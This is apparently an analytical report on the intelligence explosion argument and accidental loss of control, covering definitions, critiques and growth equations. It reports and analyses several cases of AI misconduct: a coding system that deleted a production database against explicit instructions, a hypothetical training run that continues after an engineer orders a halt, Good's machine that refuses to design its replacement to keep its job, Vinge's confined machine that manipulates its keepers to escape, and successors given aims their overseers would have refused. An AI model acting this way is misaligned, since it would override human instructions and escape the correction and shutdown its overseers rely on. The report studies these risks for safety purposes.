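# The intelligence explosion argument and accidental loss of control through complex systems

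## What do singularity, intelligence explosion and loss of control mean?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving their successors. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, named the idea in 1965, and it remains the best-known reason for thinking that humans could quickly lose control of AI. Other writers worry that people could lose control without building a runaway machine, by making mistakes with complicated systems or coming to depend on them until no one can overrule them. Both groups use the same few terms, often loosely, and this alone causes some of their disagreement.

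### Singularity

In a 1958 tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The term "singularity" has since gained more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine, many of which overlap. This section distinguishes three.

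The futurist Ray Kurzweil defines the Singularity by the pace of change. His 2005 book, in a definition that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces, describes a period of change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition doesn't require a machine to redesign itself. Kurzweil argues that advances in technology speed up later advances, so change accelerates along a curve regular enough to predict dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do whatever a human can, and 2045 for the Singularity, when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

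In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives events, the models people use to predict the future stop working. He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this limit, which he called "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, with a runaway "beyond any hope of control" soon after. His essay therefore treats the singularity and loss of control as happening together, although they need not.

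The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. A quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially. It becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date. Now suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. These times add up to two years, so the quantity passes every finite level before the second year ends. Its graph climbs towards a vertical line at the two-year mark, and that date is the singularity. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the word only in this sense and doubts that anyone in the field expects anything to actually become infinite. The claim is only that growth might follow such a curve for a while, perhaps over a very large range of abilities, before some limit takes over. Sandberg complained of readers who took the infinity literally and dismissed the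 whole subject as unphysical.

The meanings do not combine well. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict that far ahead. It also contradicts Good, since machines doing the research would presumably break the trend.

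In the following sections, "singularity" on its own means the point past which an intelligence explosion makes the future unpredictable, as it did for Vinge. The word appears mainly where other writers use it. The mathematical sense, which comes up in the discussion of growth models, is called a "finite-time singularity", and Kurzweil's sense is called "accelerating change".

### Explosion, self-improvement and takeoff

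*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sensibly treats the singularity as the supposed end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives that process.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, with or without human involvement. This broad definition, which is close to Ord's, includes cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. AI companies define the term differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any contribution by AI to a better model, while others require AI to do the whole job unaided. On the broad reading, recursive self-improvement has been happening for years, as the Cornell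 computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper, because engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Even Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, had not met the strict definition, because people still supervised the work.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regards both the self-improvement loop and the intelligence explosion as speculative, and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The question is fair as long as people choose the goals and pay for the chips. Laboratories now use AI to help build AI, but this does not establish that the help compounds into an explosion.

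Zhang and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong self-improvement, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks but its method of improvement stays the same, and each round tends to bring less improvement than the one before. For example, a program that tunes the settings of a speech recogniser doesn't get better at tuning by doing so. In strong self-improvement, the system gets better at making improvements. An intelligence explosion needs something like strong self-improvement, sustained over many rounds.

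Intelligence explosions also differ in what AI improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or expand chip production. If the software loop can drive an explosion by itself, without more or better chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. This could be the most abrupt kind, because it doesn't require building new factories.

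Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability, and people argue mostly about how fast it would be. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they would take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his bands as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months to years for a moderate one, and decades to centuries for a slow one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. Even that would be unprecedented growth, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than two decades to double.

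The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the label confuses how smooth progress is with when it happens. If AI contributes to AI research from early on, progress is smoother and very advanced AI may arrive sooner. The post recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Another post, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, reports the objection that takeoff should be measured by how much work it would take to make the systems safe, rather than by calendar time.

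Clock time is still the simplest unit for judging whether people could react, so below, a fast takeoff takes months or less and a slow one takes years or decades. The line between them is rough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed about a year and a half would pass between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. That is just long enough to count as slow here, but the European Union took more than twice as long to get its AI Act from proposal to law.

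### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, or the institutions that run on them. The term applies regardless of how that state came about.

Official definitions of loss of control differ somewhat in how severe the situation must be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, applied both kinds of definition to a real case in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control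 under the EU's wording, but not under the stricter one, because taking back control was easy. Stix and colleagues therefore propose a scale with two axes, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, running from mere deviation to human extinction. This report treats the wiped database as an accident that may be evidence about loss of control, but not as an instance of it.

The EU's definition also lists where the risk may come from, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it in full. The sources include self-improvement, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and several others, so an intelligence explosion is at most one of many. Oddly, every item concerns what a model is like or does, and none concerns the people and organisations around it.

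Assessments of loss of control often neglect the passive kind, where society comes to rely on AI too heavily to oversee it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on what it calls active loss of control, where AI systems work against oversight, and leaves the passive kind mostly to a footnote. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also cover only the active kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, because they consider a system that resists correction the hardest to recover from. That choice is defensible, but readers who rely only on such assessments will learn little about the passive kind and could mistake the lack of coverage for evidence that the risk is low.

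*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. Power alone is not enough for this, as in the paper's example of a farmer who cannot cook and goes hungry even after a great harvest. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and AI far below superhuman level can cause the loss through disruption alone. This corrects the usual picture, but the definition is too wide for this report because it includes losses that, by the paper's own account, have long existed with or without AI. The narrower definition above also allows for people losing control without an AI gaining it, but requires the loss to involve AI systems or institutions that run on them.

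Control also differs from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. Uuk and colleagues treat alignment as sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and good enough safeguards might keep a misaligned system under control.

### Machines with people around them

An institution that runs on AI is a socio-technical system, meaning machines together with the people, firms, rules and incentives that run them. The electricity grid is another. It includes power stations, wires and transformers, but also operators who match supply to demand minute by minute, a market whose prices determine which plants run, and a regulator who decides how much spare capacity the companies must keep. A blackout may be caused by any of these or by the way they interact. For example, a power line might sag on a hot afternoon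 and touch a tree that the line's owner had put off trimming because prices were low, and the operator might have no spare plant to call on because the rules did not require any, even though everyone involved roughly did their job. The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures that arise from unexpected interactions in tightly linked systems "normal accidents".

Engineers have methods for studying such things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one of them, system safety analysis, among the tools for AI. It takes in human factors and surroundings as well as components. Complex systems also have an old link to the singularity, since one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the term is the "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings growing rewards and instability until a crisis ends the pattern.

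### Two stories

Suppose a laboratory lets its best model run the research on the next one. The successor takes three weeks to develop, whereas the previous model took six months, and it is a better researcher. It produces its own successor in nine days, and that system produces another in four. At first the staff read the experiment logs, but later they read only summaries. By the sixth week, the newest system is doing work that none of them can follow. A worried engineer orders a halt, but the run continues.

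In a hypothetical country, banks begin using AI to approve loans and hospitals use it to rank patients on waiting lists, with good results. Five years later, ministries draft their budgets with it, and a minister who overrides a recommendation has to explain why. By the twelfth year, the tax model depends on the benefits model, which takes its figures from the banks. The last officials who could do the calculations by hand retire. In the twentieth year, parliament votes to change who receives a pension, but nobody can say how to make the change or what else would stop working if they switched the system off. Each step saved money, and no machine refused an order or redesigned itself.

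Both stories end with people giving an instruction they have every right to give, and nothing happening. Both also involve a feedback loop. In the laboratory, each machine makes a better machine, while in the country, each handover erodes the skills people would need to refuse the next. Only the laboratory's loop raises intelligence; the country's requires only competent software. The laboratory's staff had a few weeks to reconsider, whereas the country had twenty years but no obvious day to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* judges a gradual loss more likely than an instantaneous one. This supports the country's story as a forecast, but it isn't evidence about whether the laboratory's story is possible.

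The country's story could relate to the argument that Good began in three ways. It could be a case of it, if the argument is basically about feedback that people can't correct in time, and speed and superhuman intelligence are details. It could be evidence for it, because institutions that can't keep control of ordinary software over two decades are unlikely to keep control of something far more capable over six weeks. Or it could be a rival to it. If people can lose control without an explosion, the explosion is no longer needed to explain the danger, and the people, rules and hardware that make the country's story slow might slow the laboratory down as well.

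## What did the original argument claim, and does it hold?

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent little more than a paragraph on the intelligence explosion. Most of the paper concerns how brains store and recall meaning, which he thought engineers would have to understand before they could build such a machine. His argument breaks down into these steps:

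1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

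Steps 1 and 2 are premises, and Good inferred the rest from them. He called the explosion unquestionable and gave no further support for it. He also forecast that someone would, more likely than not, build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed a date of 1978.

Both forecasts were wrong. This suggests he misjudged how hard the first machine would be to build, but it does little to weaken his argument, which is about what happens after someone builds it. His guess about the method was more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language easily, although he also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect its parts.

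Vinge adopted the argument in 1993 and added the claim that nobody can see past the explosion. His best analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials much faster again would leave people in about the position animals are in now. Vinge's added claim is about what people can know, so it doesn't support the case that an explosion will happen. It also undercuts confident forecasts about the aftermath, including his own forecast that nobody would keep control, because they rely on models that he says would fail at that point.

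### What Good took for granted

An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion also requires it to design a machine better than itself, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why it could. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it is better at design than people are, it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself.

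This shows only that one machine could design a better one. An explosion requires that step to repeat, so each new machine must also be a better designer than its maker. The gains must not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. Intelligence must also be the only scarce input, because a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would delay even a brilliant designer.

Good never listed these assumptions, but some of his asides depend on them. He thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In the 1962 essay he supposed that going from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, but that going from there to Newton's would add only a small percentage. Both are guesses that further gains would be cheap. He also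 discussed a machine that refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that it could improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment, which assumes that such equipment is available.

The assumption about shrinking gains matters most. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it, and every later machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker. The forty-ninth machine is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. In an example from Chalmers, the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than people. Good's steps 1 to 3 are true in both cases, so they can't by themselves establish step 4.

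### A more careful version

Chalmers rebuilt the argument to make such assumptions explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. He defines intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

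One of his arguments that AI will arrive is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He supports the step to AI+ by arguing that engineers can usually extend a method once it works. Some methods can't be extended in this way. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses, and copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy smarter. Engineers can extend machine learning, though, by improving the learning algorithm or running it for longer.

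The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so the gains don't shrink. The thesis only has to hold within one class of machines, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred.

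His evidence for the thesis is weak. He points out that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence. Both replies are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis possible but with little historical support.

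Every premise in the rebuilt argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a ban, or a machine's own reluctance to build a successor. Chalmers also counts shortages of energy, money and other resources as defeaters. He expects energy to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks unwillingness or deliberate prevention is a more likely obstacle. Good's unstated assumption that nothing else is scarce has become an explicit condition. This makes the argument easier to defend but less informative, because it could be sound even if a lack of power stations prevented the explosion from ever happening.

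### Returns on thought

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats an AI's self-improvement as a form of investment. The AI uses part of its mental work to develop better algorithms or faster hardware, and the improved AI then does more work. The outcome depends on how much additional work each unit of invested work produces. He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile of uranium may split an atom and release more neutrons. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is greater than one and dies away if it is less than one.

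Applied loosely to AI, a *k* well below one gives what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so millions of artificial copies of John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would, and life goes on much as before. A *k* slightly above one gives combustion, in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that already reinvests its own discoveries, and no single system matters much compared with billions of people. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. A *k* far above one gives the intelligence explosion.

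His main reason for taking the explosion seriously is that people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. They reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computing in almost everything else, while their neurons stayed the same size and ran at the same speed. An AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence. He also uses human evolution to estimate how large the returns might be. The passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in brainpower apparently did not require exponentially more selection. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". At most, it shows that natural selection hit no barrier before reaching human intelligence. Engineers working above that level may find further gains easier or harder to achieve.

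### Do ideas run out?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the claims about growth. He argues that research gets harder over time because the easiest discoveries are made first, and that this would still be true if machines replaced human researchers. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. In computer chips, the productivity of research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

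The best reply starts from the same figures for chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years while research productivity fell sharply, because the industry hired more researchers and spent more money. Progress slows only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the research effort. Hanson describes the same opposing effects for whole economies in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Innovators use up the easy ideas, but a larger economy can explore more of the remaining ones.

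Human research effort grows through births, schooling and budgets, but in a self-improvement loop the discoveries themselves supply more or better researchers. Drug development and agriculture lack this feedback. Whether it outweighs the rising difficulty of research is an empirical question, which later work on AI software has tried to answer. Thorstad notes that several models of explosive growth already allow for diminishing research productivity. His objection therefore means that we can't assume the proportionality thesis, which weakens Good's and Chalmers's arguments, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

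Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

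Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends heavily on the units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years follows a straight line in Elo but an exponential curve in odds, because each time it becomes a ten-to-one favourite over its earlier self. Chalmers had noticed that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. So the shape of a test-score curve can neither prove nor refute the explosion. To assess the argument, we would need to know how much a better designer shortens the work of building the next designer, which none of these five tasks measures.

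### Does anything else run short?

Suppose that a new AI system takes ten months to develop, and that one of those months is spent waiting for something that thinking can't speed up. If AI reduces the other nine months to nothing, development still takes a month, so it can't become more than ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to both algorithms and hardware. Someone still has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the electricity, and a single stage that can't be sped up can delay the rest.

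Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents find ways around obstacles. The uranium in Fermi's Chicago pile did nothing to push out the neutron-absorbing rods that controlled it, but an AI that runs short of chips could rent more, steal access to other people's, or find algorithms that need fewer. This reply is good where substitutes exist but weaker where they don't, such as when a researcher has to run a long experiment to learn whether an idea works. Even a one-time tenfold speed-up would be enormous by ordinary standards. Bottlenecks are a serious obstacle to a takeoff in days or weeks, but a much smaller one to a takeoff over several years, because companies would have time to build what is missing.

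Physical limits must eventually end any intelligence explosion. Thorstad points to transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits that overheat, and chip factories that cost billions. Rapid growth also often looks unstoppable until shortly before it levels off. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

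The argument doesn't require intelligence to grow without end. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) claim only that machines would come to far surpass humanity as a whole, which could still happen if intelligence had a ceiling well above that level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop just short of the highest possible intelligence. Good suggested that it might have stopped early because a bigger head might make people top-heavy. Such limits don't apply to machines. Good also considered a limit that could apply to them, which is that a very large brain might be impossible to organise, just as firms and countries can grow too big. He preferred other explanations, and thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence has no such ceiling.

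Some of the remaining dispute is about how fast growth must be to count as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he regards such growth as often too slow to qualify. Twenty years is within the time limits that Chalmers sets. Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which is fair, but some versions of the claim are much less extraordinary than others. His demand applies most strongly to Bostrom, who thought it highly likely that a takeoff would take a few years at most. Part of Bostrom's case was that computers had improved at a steady exponential rate under roughly constant effort, but the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity shows that the effort was far from constant.

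### Is intelligence one quantity?

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that an explosion could increase. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence, but machines need not follow this pattern. If a system were excellent at algebra but very bad at judging whether a supplier is lying, it would mean very little to call it "twice as intelligent" as a person.

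Good escapes part of this objection because he defined his machine by all the activities of a clever person, not by a score. His argument still needs some quantity that grows from one generation of machines to the next. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability that helps its owner build things with more of the same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. Suppose that people write a program 10% better at programming than they are, and that skill at writing such programs rises at least in proportion to skill at programming. The program can then write a successor at least 10% better than the best that people could write. Since people wrote the program itself, the successor is at least 10% better than the program, and the same reasoning applies to the successor.

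The restatement works, but it shifts the difficulty to the links between programming and other abilities. People hope for or fear an explosion because of its effects on science, war, politics or happiness, and skill in these doesn't obviously produce more of itself. It would explode only if it rose along with programming skill. Chalmers regards the strength of these links as an open question. He thinks some may be indirect. Great skill at design probably wouldn't make a machine happy, but it might enable the machine to create others that are. For loss of control, the important links are between programming and abilities such as persuasion, planning and breaking into computers. Breaking into computers is closely related to programming. Persuasion is less closely related, and an explosion in programming skill would not necessarily make a machine highly persuasive.

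Another objection is that intelligence exists but doesn't account for most of people's ability to solve problems. *The intelligence explosion revisited* distinguishes intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools and other artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. The paper concludes that if machines had to overtake people in techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive.

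This fits how engineers work. An excellent chip designer alone on an island could not design chips without software, colleagues or a factory. An AI that replaced the designer would have the software and could copy what it learned to thousands of other instances, which no human can do, but it would not automatically have the factory. The distinction is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion that depends on better hardware than to a software intelligence explosion, where most of the tools are programs.

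### What a sound argument would leave open

Even if every objection fails and the gains never shrink, Good's argument gives no timescale. By "explosive", Good meant far faster than anything that had happened in any science before, which doesn't specify a rate. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes forty-nine generations. That would be less than a year at one generation a week, and about a century at one every two years. Chalmers leaves "soon after" out of his step-by-step proof of AI++ and adds it back using a separate premise, that such machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

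The Chicago pile shows how much the speed of a chain reaction can matter. Yudkowsky recounts that Fermi pulled out a control rod in small steps until *k* reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons from a splitting atom come out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have sustained itself at either speed, but at the faster one nobody could have put the rod back in time.

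The argument also doesn't specify the machine's motives. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) says that an explosion could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing is to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1965 Good believed human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times what one economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes to be worth to the world, but noted that "the sign is uncertain". Yudkowsky likewise thinks whether the result is good or bad depends on the AI's goals.

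Thorstad explains that Bostrom and Yudkowsky add two theses to get from an intelligence explosion to a catastrophe. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The second is that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. A person could accept that an intelligence explosion will happen, reject either thesis, and expect humans to stay in control.

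Good addresses control only in step 5, with the proviso that the machine be docile, and later writers often drop it. Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Thorstad all quote the passage but stop before the proviso. Vinge quotes the proviso but rejects the hope behind it, writing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not think that people could confine it. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. The example is persuasive about whether the machine could escape, but Vinge assumes that it would want to, and Good's five steps give no reason to think so.

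Docility would also have to last. Chalmers warns that even if the first machine has aims its makers approve of, its successors may not. In a crisis, it might have to build a successor too quickly to get the aims right, and the work could have unforeseen effects. If, for illustration, each machine passed on its aims intact 99 times out of 100, and failures were independent, the chance that 49 handovers in a row would succeed is about 61%. A machine might deliberately give its successor aims that the people in charge would have refused, or it might try to pass on the right aims and accidentally make a mistake. In both cases, Good's proviso fails while intelligence keeps rising as steps 1 to 4 describe.

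## When would self-improvement lead to sudden growth?

Good never gave a rate for his explosion. To get one, most recent work starts from an equation for how quickly ability grows:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which A, the ability of the best AI system, is rising at a given moment. On the right, k is a fixed number that sets the overall pace (it has nothing to do with the *k* of the Chicago pile), and the power p measures how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. Suppose A starts at 1, k is 1, and time runs in years. A then reaches these levels:

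| p | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 2 years | After 10 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 11 | linear |
| ½ | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 36 | quadratic |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 22,026 | exponential |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | none | none | hyperbolic, infinite after one year |

When p is 0, ability makes no difference to progress, and A gains 1 every year. When p is between 0 and 1, a better system makes faster progress, but its percentage growth falls as it improves. When p is 1, percentage growth stays constant. When p is above 1, percentage growth rises along with A, and A passes every finite level before a fixed date. This is called a finite-time singularity.

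Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows why. The percentage growth rate is k × A^(p−1), so if p is 2, doubling A doubles that rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table's last row, the doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, which add up to one year. If p is 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. Growth accelerates much more gently, but doubling times that shrink by a fixed percentage always have a finite sum, so there is still a singularity, only later. The roboticist Hans Moravec found a formula for the date in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003). With the same starting values and p = 1 + 1/n, the singularity comes after n years, which is one year if p is 2, ten years if p is 1.1, and a century if p is 1.01.

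### Where the power comes from

The usual way to find p for AI research borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a society accumulates ideas. As Ord writes it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. The power λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend effort coordinating. The power β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same workforce, every doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β, so a β of 1 halves it.

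If the workforce never grows, the power on A is 1−β, which is below 1, so A grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained technology's exponential growth by adding that the population had also grown exponentially.

Now replace the people with AI. Let A measure the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of chips that run it. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

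dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, δ × C^λ is constant, and the equation reduces to the one we began with, where p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas slows it.

The letter r has different meanings in different sources. Ord uses it for the power p, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and most of the economists use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Below, r always means the ratio.

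Each doubling of the workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate of A by 2^λ, and each doubling of A divides it by 2^β. One doubling of the workforce therefore offsets the slowdown from λ/β doublings of A. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of A also doubles the workforce. If the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, the larger workforce more than offsets the slowdown, and progress accelerates.

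Because p = 1 + β(r − 1), p is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two can otherwise differ a lot. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is 2 but p is only 1.2. When β is close to 1, p and r are nearly equal, so it is easy to miss that one has been confused with the other. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of 1.386 and a p of 1.39. (A λ above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way, which Jones's equation normally rules out.) Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate that the whole series takes 19 months. They use these values only as an illustration.

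Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the ratio is preferable because data can determine it directly. Data can determine the separate powers only up to a common scale factor, because the level of technology has no natural unit.

### More researchers or better ones?

The step L = C × A treats a more efficient AI as a larger workforce, so the equation describes what Ord calls a "labour explosion" and does not directly model intelligence. Tadepalli objects that it also implies, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

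Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1. The tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to be spread across more and more tasks if only capability does.

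Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on intelligence. Tadepalli's result suggests that the model may also overestimate growth, because it assumes AI can already do every research task. I find it hard to say which error is larger, but both mean that an r above 1 for efficiency doesn't settle whether growth would be sudden.

### Improvement comes in rounds

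All these equations assume that any improvement, however small, speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone placed too near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Such short steps are often inaudible, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI research may last months or years.

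Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Suppose each round takes six months and adds A² to ability, A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. After five years it has 209 digits, but it is still finite, because each round adds a finite amount and only so many rounds fit before any given date. The continuous equation with the same figures reaches infinity after six months, when the version in rounds has only reached 2. The results differ because gains in the continuous equation speed up growth immediately, while gains in the version in rounds have no effect on growth until the next system.

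Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion after keeping the equation continuous but adding a fixed delay between improving the software and using it. They found that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect instantly.

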